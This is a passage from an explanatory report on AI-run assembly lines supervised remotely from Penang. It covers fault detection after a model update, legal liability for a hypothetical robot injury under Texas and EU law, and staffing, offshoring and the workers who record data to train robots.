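| | Detected after ten minutes | Detected after eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect units | About 52 | 2,480 |
| Still at stations 10 to 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Already off the line | About 41 | 2,469 |
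| Time to test them all, at three minutes each | 2.6 hours | 124 hours |
| Units with a bent pin, at one in 50 | About 1 | About 50 |

The first batch fits on a trolley, and one person can test it before the end of the shift. The second needs pallets, several testers and a check of whether any units have already gone to customers. Testing a small sample wouldn't justify releasing the rest, because a random sample of 50 units would have a 36% chance of including no bent pins.

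The count is also correct only if no station other than station 9 changed. If all 20 stations had received the update, up to 20 partly built units already on the line at 1 a.m. would be suspect too. If ten lines had installed it at station 9, there would be about 520 suspect units after ten minutes and 24,800 after eight hours.

**Restart.** Someone in Houston clears station 9 and watches it run its first cycles at reduced speed on scrap units. Production then resumes, but new units stay on hold until the repair is confirmed. Ten normal averages on the control chart are enough to confirm that the force fault is fixed, as they were for the worn pad. The chart can't be used to confirm that the bent pins have stopped, so the inspector tests the next 150 units electrically. If one unit in 50 still had a bent pin, testing 150 would find at least one such unit about 95% of the time.

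The developers receive the faulty model, the force readings and the video. They add this connector and an electrical test to the checks for the next version, which first runs at one station in Houston, in the daytime, with someone beside it.

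## Establishing who is responsible when something goes wrong

The failures so far have led to lost units and time. If one injures somebody, safety inspectors, insurers and perhaps a court will have to decide who was responsible. On the example line, the people who might be held responsible work for several companies in at least two countries.

### An accident at station 9

At 3:10 a.m. in Houston, a connector jams at station 9 and the robot pauses. A technician who works for the plant owner opens the guard door and reaches in to free the connector. Opening the door should break the safety circuit, but technicians on an earlier shift got tired of resetting it and left a spare key in the door switch, so the circuit still registers the door as shut.

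In Penang, a supervisor employed by a contractor receives a request to restart. The robot's model has misclassified a technician's grey sleeve as a cable, so the screen shows the cell as clear, and a fixture hides the technician from the only camera. Because the guard has apparently stayed shut, the line's rules allow a restart without sending anyone to look. The supervisor approves the request, and the arm moves and breaks the technician's hand.

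| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | The building, the technicians, the door switches | Technicians were using a spare key |
| Contractor | The supervisors' training and workload | Supervisors almost never refused a restart |
| Supervisor | The approval | What the screen showed |
| Integrator, which built the line | The choice of switch and camera positions | The fixture blocks part of the view |
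| Robot maker | The arm and its controller | How fast the arm moves after a pause |
| Model supplier | The robot foundation model | Its training images included few sleeves |

Any of the companies could have prevented the accident by sharing or acting on what it knew. None of them had all the relevant information, which is common when a company divides a job among specialists.

### Workplace-safety law in Texas

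The plant owner has the clearest duties because it employs the technician. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on this general duty and on broader rules about guards and hazardous energy.

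OSHA's hazardous energy rule normally requires anyone servicing a machine to cut its power and lock it off. Minor, routine jobs during production, which can include clearing a jam, are exempt only if the worker has other effective protection. A guard doesn't provide that protection if someone has defeated its safety switch with a spare key. OSHA would probably cite the owner, and having the supervisors in Penang would be no defence.

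When several employers share a site, OSHA's policy also allows it to cite one employer for creating a hazard to another's workers. But the Act covers work done in the United States, so OSHA probably couldn't cite the contractor for a decision its employee made in Malaysia. OSHA doesn't fine individual workers.

The technician's compensation depends on whether the owner has workers' compensation insurance, which Texas makes optional for most private employers. If the owner has it, the insurer pays medical bills and part of the lost wages regardless of fault, and in return the technician generally can't sue the owner. If the owner has none, the technician can sue for negligence, and the owner can't reduce the claim by arguing that the technician was partly to blame.

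### Claims against the other companies

The technician can also sue the contractor, because an employer is liable for the mistakes its employees make at work. The technician could sue the supervisor too, but the supervisor is unlikely to have much money. The contractor would argue that any careful person looking at that screen would have approved the restart. This is a good defence of the supervisor, but a weaker one for the contractor if it trained its staff to approve restarts from a single camera view.

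Claims against the integrator, robot maker and model supplier come under product liability. To prove a design defect in Texas, the technician has to show that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented the injury or made it much less likely. The case against the integrator is fairly strong, because the integrator could have chosen a coded switch that spare keys can't operate and added a second camera. The robot maker is in a better position because its arm followed the controller's commands, and the maker of a sound component isn't normally liable for how someone else builds it into a larger machine.

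The model supplier's liability is the hardest to establish. American courts haven't settled whether software by itself counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but that was an early ruling and doesn't bind Texas courts. The technician would also have to show that a safer model was feasible. Kube and colleagues concluded that industrial readiness depends less on benchmark results than on building safety into systems that others can audit. The supplier could cite their survey to argue that nobody else had a safer model, while the technician could argue from it that the integrator shouldn't have relied on any such model to detect people.

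Suppose a jury puts the technician's loss at $1 million and divides the blame among the parties. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless that share is above 50%.

| Party | Share of blame | What the technician can collect by suing |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner, insured | 40% | Nothing |
| Contractor | 25% | $250,000, if a Malaysian court enforces it |
| Integrator | 20% | $200,000 |
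| Model supplier | 10% | $100,000 |
| Robot maker | 5% | $50,000 |

The technician can count on $350,000 from the lawsuit. Workers' compensation also pays something, but its insurer can usually claim money back from the lawsuit proceeds.

### A defective unit instead of an injury

Now suppose nobody in Houston gets hurt, but a unit with a bent pin passes inspection, overheats and burns a customer. The plant owner made the unit, so it is liable in Texas for a manufacturing defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. The customer doesn't need to know whether the inspection AI missed the pin or a supervisor in Penang released the unit from the holding lane. That question matters later, when the owner tries to recover its costs from the contractor or the AI supplier. Whether it can recover them depends mostly on their contracts.

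If the unit simply stops working, product liability doesn't normally apply and the buyer has to rely on the warranty.

A maker of consumer products must also report a potentially serious hazard to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect one. If the case is unclear, the maker can take up to ten working days to investigate. The first evidence may appear in Penang, for example when a supervisor notices the same fault in several held units, so the contractor has to pass it on to the maker during the same shift.

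### The same line in the EU

Three EU laws matter most if the plant is in Europe. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the design of machines. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for harm from defective products. The third is the AI Act, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended.

| EU law | Start date | Does it cover the robot at station 9? |
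|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 | Yes, including its software |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for listed uses such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation |

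The Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Products already on the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules. The Digital Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 (EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database) and took effect on 27 July (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*). It didn't change the start date of the Machinery Regulation.

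Assume that the European line starts up in March 2027, with supervisors in Penang and the same accident.

#### The Machinery Regulation

Machines arranged to work as a whole count as one machine under the Machinery Regulation, so the integrator will usually be the manufacturer of the entire line. If the plant owner builds the line for its own use, the owner is the manufacturer.

The owner can also take on a manufacturer's duties later by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't plan, that adds a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Adding remote restart to an existing line could qualify, though a routine model update usually wouldn't.

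Under the rules on starting, the operator at each control position must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine has to give a warning and leave people time to get out or stop it. The console in Penang is a control position, but its camera view wasn't good enough for the operator to make sure the zone was empty. The door switch should have prevented the start anyway, and the regulation requires guards that are hard to bypass. It also requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, which surely includes a spare key. The integrator therefore couldn't put all the blame on the technicians.

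An outside body must assess a machine-learning system that performs a safety function if the system's behaviour can change as it learns. The model may have needed this assessment if people's safety depended on its "cell clear" message. If the message was only meant to help the robot find parts, nobody should have relied on it for protection.

The Machinery Regulation also has rules for a remote "supervisor", but only for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless cart that takes parts to the line. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

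That last rule seems to prohibit the plan for the cart to carry on for two minutes after the link to Penang fails. The rule doesn't apply to the arm at station 9, which is bolted to the floor. A wheeled robot that moves between stations would probably count as mobile, so two robots doing the same job could come under different rules. The arm must still meet the general requirement that a lost connection must not create a hazard.

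These rules apply to whoever designs the machine. The employer who uses it has duties under other EU directives and the national laws that implement them. One of those directives, on work equipment, requires a similar check for people in the danger zone before the machine starts.

#### The Product Liability Directive

The injured technician would have an easier product claim in the EU than in Texas. The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so the model supplier can't argue that it sold only code. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a robot is still liable for the result.

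The technician has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume one when a defect is likely but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. The defendant may then try to disprove the defect.

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence when the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the robot maker had sent station 9 a new model the week before, it couldn't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe on delivery.

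The supervisor's approval wouldn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the technician, because the directive doesn't allow reductions for a third party's act. The technician's own fault can reduce the amount, which would matter if the technician had put the key in the switch. If several companies are liable, the technician can claim the full amount from any of them. In the Texas example the model supplier paid $100,000, but under the directive it could have to pay the whole $1 million and then seek the others' shares from them.

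The directive applies less clearly to the contractor. It covers makers of products and components, and certain digital services that a product needs to work. A lawyer might argue that remote supervision is such a service if the robot can't restart without it, but it is far from clear that a court would agree. If the court disagreed, the claim against the contractor would be an ordinary negligence claim under national law.

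A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims of that kind, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of AI suppliers. The Parliament is divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

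The Product Liability Directive also applies to the unit with the bent pin if the Houston plant sells it in Europe. The customer can claim from the EU importer as well as the manufacturer. The directive covers fire damage to a home but not damage to equipment used only for work, so a business whose machine the unit destroyed would need another legal basis for its claim.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act covers factory machinery, but since July 2026 it has done so mostly indirectly. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a machine maker should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

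The line that opens in March 2027 would therefore run for up to 17 months before those requirements apply. Technical standards are also late. The October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI.

Not all AI on the line will count as high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The Digital Omnibus explains that AI used solely for performance or for quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function, so the scheduling and inspection software probably falls outside the definition. The robot model is harder to classify because its supplier may have sold it only for handling connectors, but its failure injured someone.

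The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring and reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out the article that requires users of high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That article is the most relevant to the supervisor in Penang, and a plant owner would be wise to follow it voluntarily.

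Companies that use AI must already take steps to improve AI literacy among their staff and others who operate it on their behalf, which appears to include a contractor's supervisors in Penang. If so, the owner would have to provide some training on the line's scheduling and inspection software, though it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Contracts, courts and missing logs

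Companies often try to settle responsibility in advance with an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. The owner's contract might require the contractor to pay for any accident that follows a supervisor's approval. In Texas, a contract can make one company pay for another's negligence only if that obligation is express and conspicuous. An insured employer can also lose its protection by signing an indemnity. If the owner promised the integrator before the accident to cover such claims, it may have to repay the integrator's $200,000.

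An indemnity doesn't bind the technician, who never signed it, and the Product Liability Directive forbids using a contract to limit what an injured person can claim under the Directive. The indemnity also doesn't make the accident less likely, and may make it more likely if the owner stops worrying about spare keys because the contractor will pay.

Distance makes legal action against the contractor slow and uncertain. A Texas court could probably hear the case, since the contractor deliberately controls machines in Houston every day. But if the contractor has no assets in the United States, the technician would need a Malaysian court's help to collect. Malaysia's system for registering foreign judgments doesn't include American ones, so the technician would have to bring a new case there based on the Texas judgment. A Texas court also can't compel a Malaysian supervisor to come and testify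 if the supervisor isn't a party to the case.

Logs may be the only other account of what happened. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Both records exist solely to show authorities that the machine meets the rules. They don't have to include the camera view in Penang or the length of the supervisor's queue, and the safety-decision data could be gone before the three-year limit for an injured person to bring a claim.

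Court-ordered disclosure only partly fills this gap. The Product Liability Directive lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence it has, but that doesn't help if the company never made a record. The screen recordings may belong to the contractor, who may not be a defendant in the product case.

### The moral crumple zone

When knowledge is divided and logs are missing, the supervisor's click may be the clearest fact in the case, and the supervisor is likely to be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist of technology, compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human nearest to a complex automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system, even though that person had little control over it.

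One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open. Operators thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. The "cell clear" message at station 9 has the same flaw, because it looks like a fact about the cell but is only the model's conclusion.

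A later case shows that prosecutors may charge the person supervising a machine but not the company operating it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But investigators also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency.

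Experiments suggest that jurors could react similarly. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more than the car. But they read only short written scenarios, and a trial gives jurors much more information about the machine.

Naming an individual approver is still useful, because somebody has to be able to refuse a restart, and people tend to examine a decision more carefully when it carries their name. A named approver also gives the technician in Houston a specific person to call. Without one, the five companies could each blame the others.

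The pharmaceutical industry shows how a named approver can work. In the EU, a "qualified person" must certify each batch of medicine before the manufacturer releases it. The law specifies the education and experience this person must have, and they can check the batch records and refuse certification. A remote supervisor with one camera view and a few seconds to decide has the same formal role but lacks most of this support. Elish's argument is therefore a better reason to give approvers real control than to get rid of them.

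### Waymo's agents in the Philippines

Remote supervision from the Philippines has already led to a public dispute about responsibility in road transport. In February 2026 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee that some of the people who assist its driverless taxis work there. He said that they give guidance but the car stays in control of the driving. Senator Markey, who had questioned him, objected to having people overseas influence cars on American roads, partly because of delay and the risk of cyber attack.

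If the car is always in charge, the company behind it should bear most of the blame for a crash. But wrong guidance can still lead a car to break the law, as in the school-bus case in Markey's later report.

The same problem would arise on the example line if the contractor described its supervisors as advisers. A supervisor who answers "yes" to "Is the cell clear?" has only given information, but the arm moves just as it would after a start command. Responsibility should depend on what the answer causes, whatever the contract calls it. The comparison is limited, because road law differs from workplace law and the testimony didn't settle who would pay after a crash.

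### What to settle before the first shift

Anyone in Houston or Penang should be able to stop a station, but only the person who currently has control should be able to request a start. A technician at the cell can veto any restart. If the contractor loses money for every minute of downtime, its supervisors will feel pressure to approve restarts, so the contract shouldn't penalize it for minutes lost to a refused restart.

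Neither US nor EU law requires a general licence to supervise a fixed assembly robot from abroad, so the owner has to set its own qualifications for supervisors. These could include a week on the factory floor in Houston, tests on recorded faults and a yearly refresher. The diploma and year's experience that GlobalFoundries asked for are a sensible starting point, but they don't show that a supervisor knows a particular line.

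The log should include the number of requests waiting, the time taken to decide and the state of every guard switch, as well as the video, sensor data and screen contents already kept for repairs. Both the owner and the contractor should be able to read the log but not alter it.

Video of every intervention would need little storage. At 6.2 interventions an hour, the line has about 54,300 a year. Two minutes of video from three cameras, at 5 megabits per second each, takes 225 megabytes per intervention, or about 12 terabytes a year. The company could keep routine recordings for three years and move anything connected with an injury or a serious near miss to a separate archive. Ten years is a reasonable minimum for the archive, because that is the usual outer limit for claims under the EU directive, and Texas allows some product claims for up to 15 years. Video of workers is personal data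 in Europe, so the company has to justify these periods and restrict who can watch it.

**Incident reporting.** US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The reporting period can start when someone acting for the employer, possibly the supervisor in Penang, learns of the injury. The plan should name one person in Houston to make the report and one in Penang to preserve the recordings. It should also cover near misses, since a report about the spare key could have prevented the accident.

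The owner should check that the contractor's insurance policy covers injuries in the United States and claims in American courts, and that the limit is high enough. It should also look for exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability cover, and it isn't obvious whether a robot foundation model counts as generative AI. Each company should get a written answer from its insurer.

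**Time, information and power.** Before relying on an approval, and again after any accident, the owner can test whether the supervisor was really able to prevent harm:

- Did the supervisor have enough time to look, given the other requests waiting?
- Did the screen show what the supervisor needed to know, and could the supervisor ask for another view or call someone at the cell?
- Could the supervisor refuse without a penalty, and would the machine have stayed stopped?

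In the accident at station 9, the answer to the second question is no. The camera view hid the technician and the guard signal was false, so no amount of time would have helped unless the supervisor had phoned Houston, which the rules didn't require.

The owner can run this test in advance by staging restart requests with recorded images and a powered-off robot. Some of the images show a dummy arm partly hidden in the cell. If supervisors approve a third of the requests that show the arm, the approval step isn't an effective safeguard. Even if they refuse 30 out of 30, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. That is too high for approval to be the only protection against injury, so the door switch still has to work.

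## Organising the jobs on site and abroad

In the accident at station 9, the technician and the supervisor each relied on someone they had probably never met. Everyone who works on a remotely supervised line does the same, so the company has to design the jobs in Houston and Penang together.

### One night on the example line

In winter, a supervisor in Penang takes control of the line at 8 a.m., which is 6 p.m. in Houston. The night technicians in Houston start at 7 p.m. One of them loads a crooked connector at station 9 to check that the request for help reaches Penang, then calls the supervisor to pass on what the day technicians said.

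At 99.9% task success, the supervisor can expect about 74 requests in 12 hours. If remote help fails as often as it does in Telexistence's shops, about 19 of them need someone in Houston.

The technicians clear those jams, replace worn gripper pads, wipe camera lenses and refill the trays of connectors. Sometimes a technician also handles parts for the supervisor, for instance by tilting a unit so that the supervisor can see its underside on camera. This takes patience, because the supervisor's "stop there" arrives more than half a second late.

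A process analyst in Penang compares several weeks of records rather than answering requests, and might find that station 9 jams more often with connectors from one supplier. An engineer then picks out the failed insertions, decides which ones the robot's model should learn from, retrains it and tests the new version. The engineer can work anywhere, but new demonstrations usually need a real robot and someone to guide it. The Siemens packing trial used 2,535 demonstrations for one job.

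### The jobs companies have created

Air Liquide divides its remote work in a similar way. When it opened its centre near Lyon, it created "real-time pilots", who stay in constant contact with the plants, and "analysts", who study production and energy use. It has also advertised for a "Production Execution Pilot" to operate several air separation units across the Asia-Pacific region. These units split air into its component gases, and Air Liquide says the pilot adjusts each one's output to customers' demand and to the cheapest operating point.

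Intel's remote jobs have moved further from the factory over time. Intel's *NMDMO Remote Operations Center Technician* describes a job in New Mexico at a workstation off the factory floor, planning and carrying out the movement of material. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some remote operations technicians worked from home while others stayed in the on-site centre. Jeff Walsh, who ran manufacturing IT, said in IndustryWeek's *A Look at Intel's Approach to Remote Operation* that this had proved the job could be done remotely. He added that Intel was considering more globally centralised operations, partly to save money.

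By June 2026 Intel had a "global command center" for advanced packaging, the work of joining several chips into one component. Intel's *Defect Review Technician* (2026) advertises a job at the center, in Penang, that includes classifying defects and helping to decide what happens to batches on hold. This is a different job from the one in New Mexico, which concerns the flow of material rather than its quality, but a chipmaker once needed people near the machines to do either.

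GlobalFoundries advertises jobs at a wide range of skill levels. One advertisement says the purpose of a Penang job is to process wafers by operating equipment remotely, which is closer to running machines than to making decisions about wafers, as the company's engineers do. *Associate Engineer, Manufacturing Operations (Remote)* places another job in a "business process outsourcing team", a term more often used for call centre and payroll work. A third advertisement, *Sr. Associate Engineer, Process Engineering (F8 Litho)* (2026), covers control charts, fault detection and troubleshooting of tools. The job board lists the experience required as "0 year(s) or above".

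These are jobs at chip and gas plants. An assembly line would need the same roles, but with more technicians, because loose parts jam more often than wafers in sealed boxes or gas.

### How many people stay in Houston

The technicians' 19 jobs a night come to about 1.6 an hour. If each takes ten minutes, they fill about a quarter of one person's time. The line still needs two technicians, because nobody should work inside a robot cell without someone nearby to help, and because one may be busy at station 14 when station 9 jams. The quality audits described earlier keep an inspector busy almost continuously.

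| Position, covered around the clock | Place | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Two technicians | Houston | 8.4 |
| One inspector | Houston | 4.2 |
| One remote supervisor | Penang | 4.2 |

Even before counting the people who deliver parts and take away finished units, three-quarters of these jobs stay in Houston. If task success rises to 99.99%, one supervisor can cover five lines with colleagues on call, which leaves less than one full-time supervisor's job per line in Penang. The number of technicians falls much less, because safety requires a minimum number, and they can cover several lines only if those lines are in the same building. Better robots would therefore probably cut the jobs abroad first.

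The staffing minimum should work like any other limit on the line. If one of the two technicians goes home ill, the line can keep running, but any job that requires someone inside a station's guard has to wait until a second person arrives.

Finding these technicians may be harder than finding supervisors. Safir (2026) argues in *Foreign Owned. Domestic Based. Who Leads The Plant's Automation?* that expensive equipment underperforms when a plant manager can't recruit, train and keep maintenance staff, technicians and controls engineers (who program and repair the machines' controllers). Siemens has promised to train 200,000 electricians and manufacturing experts in the United States by 2030.

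### What changed at GE Appliances

GE Appliances is a useful comparison because AI checks the assembly while people still do much of it. At its Georgia plant, cameras stop the line when they detect a wrong part. The clearest documented change there is in the managers' work.

NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes how Bill Good, the company's head of manufacturing, can see from headquarters in Kentucky which machines are down in nine plants and why. He used to phone plant managers to ask how they were running. Now he asks, "Why are you running so poorly?" The managers start the day with AI-generated reports on likely problems and remedies. These plants are in the same country as headquarters, but a supervisor in Penang would have the same advantage over a local manager, and might be the one to tell them about a bad night at the plant.

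The company has started to use AI to plan staffing on the factory floor, and moves people to other tasks when one area needs fewer of them. According to AlbanyCEO's *Built for America* (2025), the plant's use of robots has more than tripled, and employees can take robotics training with a local technical college. *GE Appliances Expands Factory AI With 800 Gemini Enterprise Agents* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company now has more than 800 AI agents across manufacturing, logistics and its supply chain.

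The plant also added 600 jobs in a $180 million expansion. GE Appliances told Assembly Magazine that making an appliance takes "a fraction of the workers it once did", yet the company has created more than 4,000 jobs. Both can be true if output grows fast enough. The increase in jobs isn't evidence that AI created them, because a bigger plant needs more people anyway.

NPR's account of the AI quotes only managers. *This factory was severely short on workers. Then it offered flexible work* (NPR, 2026) quotes workers at the same plant, but about their hours. In a typical week, about 450 people choose four-hour shifts through an app, in exchange for lower pay and almost no benefits. Ruth Ransom, 68, often chooses quality control because the assembly line is faster and more tiring. "It's your choice," she told NPR. "I love it." Inspection is the work that AI cameras do best, so a plant that automates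 it may lose some of the jobs that suit older workers.

### Workers who record training data

Some people whose work shapes AI-run factories never see the robots. Developers want millions of hours of video of human hands at work, filmed from the worker's point of view, and India has become an important place to collect it.

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, six days a week for $90 a month. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that managers had told her to wear a camera three times before she learned from its reporter that the footage was for training robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. Some other workers volunteer because they are paid by the hour to record.

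The Wire's *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back* includes interviews with 20 workers from two garment factories near Delhi, whose managers had them wear head cameras for two weeks in March and April 2026. One explanation was that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, and another was that the videos would train future workers. Some managers said nobody had told them the purpose either. One tailor and his friends opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones, and found that the devices had recorded their conversations as well as their hands.

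GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that factories were paid for taking part in the data collection, while workers said they got no extra pay. The workers received a carton of mango drink. One of them, Sonu Kumar, earned 15,108 rupees (about £115) a month, which rose to 18,500 rupees after strikes over pay across the area.

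Egolab.AI, the start-up behind the cameras, told factories that workers opt in and can withdraw at any time. In Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, workers at Pearl Global, one of the factories, said nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had obtained consent "in our own way". Egolab also offered factories a free report on how workers spent their time. Its sample report attributed 51% of idle time to socialising, so recordings made to train robots could also get workers into trouble for talking.

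The workers had some power to resist. They kept taking the cameras off, which spoiled the footage. A manager at the other factory said nobody had worn a camera for all eight hours. Both factories dropped the trial.

Kumar said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. Most of the Pearl Global workers whom Scroll met doubted that robots would replace them. One thought a machine might stitch a shirt but asked whether it could stitch a coat properly. The head of Objectways, which sells recordings for training robots, also expects robots to cost more than workers in India. But factories in countries with higher wages may use the robots, and then the people who lose their jobs would live in different places from the people who supply the data.

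These interviews cover only a few factories, so they can't show how common such treatment is. In *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (Arab News, 2026), India's oldest trade union says that using workers to build automation tools adds to existing exploitation. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, told Scroll that individual consent isn't enough, because footage of one person's hands can affect everyone who does the same work. She argues for collective rights over such data.

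In Penang, too, each time a supervisor corrects the robot at station 9, the recording can help train a model that needs less supervision. Before the first shift, supervisors should know whether the company will use the recordings that way, who else can buy them and whether supervisors will receive any of the proceeds.

### The dispute over moving physical work abroad

Supporters of remote physical work argue that it makes jobs safer and cleaner. Someone who drives an excavator from an office breathes no dust and can't be crushed if the machine tips over. On the example line the benefit is smaller, because a technician in Houston still does the most dangerous remaining task, reaching into a stopped cell.

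Remote work can also open physical jobs to older and disabled people. At a café in Tokyo run by the robotics company OryLab, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots that they control from home. This is good evidence of wider access, but factory work can allow much less time for each task. A café customer will wait a minute for a coffee, whereas a new unit arrives every 11.6 seconds on the example line. Supervisory control would suit more people than teleoperation because it needs fewer fast, precise hand movements.

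The third argument is labour shortages. Japanese shops struggle to find people to restock shelves, and Objectways' clients want robots for work such as tapping rubber trees and cleaning remote solar panels. Manish Agarwal, who runs an Indian training-data company, imagines a welder in India managing a machine abroad, according to Dawn. The example line would do little for a shortage in Houston, because most of the line's jobs stay there.

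Mark Graham, who studies digital labour at the Oxford Internet Institute, warns of surveillance, deskilling and pressure on wages. All three are plausible on the example line. The logs that can protect a supervisor after an accident also record every pause. A request that offers three responses can reduce a skilled job to picking one. Once a company can supervise a factory in Houston from Penang, it can threaten to move the work again, to somewhere with lower wages. The Manila operators earn about as much as call-centre agents, although they control machinery.

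The jobs that move aren't always poor ones. *GlobalFoundries opens new Malaysia office to support global ops* (2023), from Malaysia's investment agency, MIDA, describes the 300 jobs at the Penang hub as "high-value", and they include engineering. The agency would probably say so anyway, because its purpose is to attract investment, but process engineers gain skills they can take to another employer.

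The extent of offshoring is also disputed. BuilderX, a Chinese company that makes remote-control systems for construction machinery, says none of its customers uses overseas operators yet. Those customers can already run machines without a driver in the cab, so the technology alone evidently isn't enough to move the job abroad.

The savings may also be smaller than they look. If a supervisor in Penang costs $60,000 a year less than one in Houston, the company saves $252,000 a year across 4.2 employees. Good told NPR that a stopped line costs GE Appliances $300 to $500 a minute. At that rate, eight to 14 extra hours of stoppages a year, less than 0.2% of the time, would cancel the saving. A manufacturer that moves supervision only for the wages therefore needs to be very sure that distance won't slow repairs.

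### Employment, pay and injuries

Good causal evidence exists on factory robots, less on factory AI. None of the studies here isolates the effect of remote supervision.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Firms in booming areas may buy more robots, which would make robots look good for employment. To avoid this bias, the two economists predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from how quickly the same industries in Europe had adopted them. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

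Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) used a similar method for Germany and found no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs, but business services gained about as many. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation. The manufacturing losses came from firms hiring fewer young people.

The World Bank's *How New Technologies Are Reshaping Work in East Asia and Pacific* (2025) reports a more favourable result for Malaysia and four of its neighbours. In Vietnam, places with greater robot use gained about 10% in employment and 5% in labour income. Across the five countries, robots created around 2 million jobs for skilled formal workers between 2018 and 2022 and displaced 1.4 million low-skilled ones. Younger workers gained most, while many older assembly workers moved to worse-paid, less secure jobs.

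The results differ partly because of differences between the countries. A growing exporter can sell the extra output that robots make possible, so it hires more people elsewhere in the factory. The average gains also hide losses for some workers, such as an assembler who can't get the training for a technician's job at the example line.

The best evidence on AI in manufacturing comes from Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), who used US Census Bureau data on factories in 2017 and 2021. They found that adopting industrial AI caused plants to shed workers, buy more robots and become less productive in the short run, though earlier adopters that survived later grew faster. AI has improved a lot since 2021, so its effects today may be quite different.

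Robots generally make factory work safer. Rania Gihleb and colleagues (2022) applied the exposure method to US injury records and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure cut annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. Areas with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol, which may reflect job losses.

Safety also depends on the pace of the work left to people. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more minor ones. Robots brought the shelves to the workers, who walked less but repeated the same movements more often. A company could create a similar problem on the example line by cutting the technicians to the minimum and measuring how fast they clear jams.

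### Learning a process that nobody runs by hand

Skills fade when people stop using them, and a supervisor who joins after automation may never learn them. An experienced assembler knows how a connector feels just before it seats, but a newcomer in Penang who has only seen the force curve does not.

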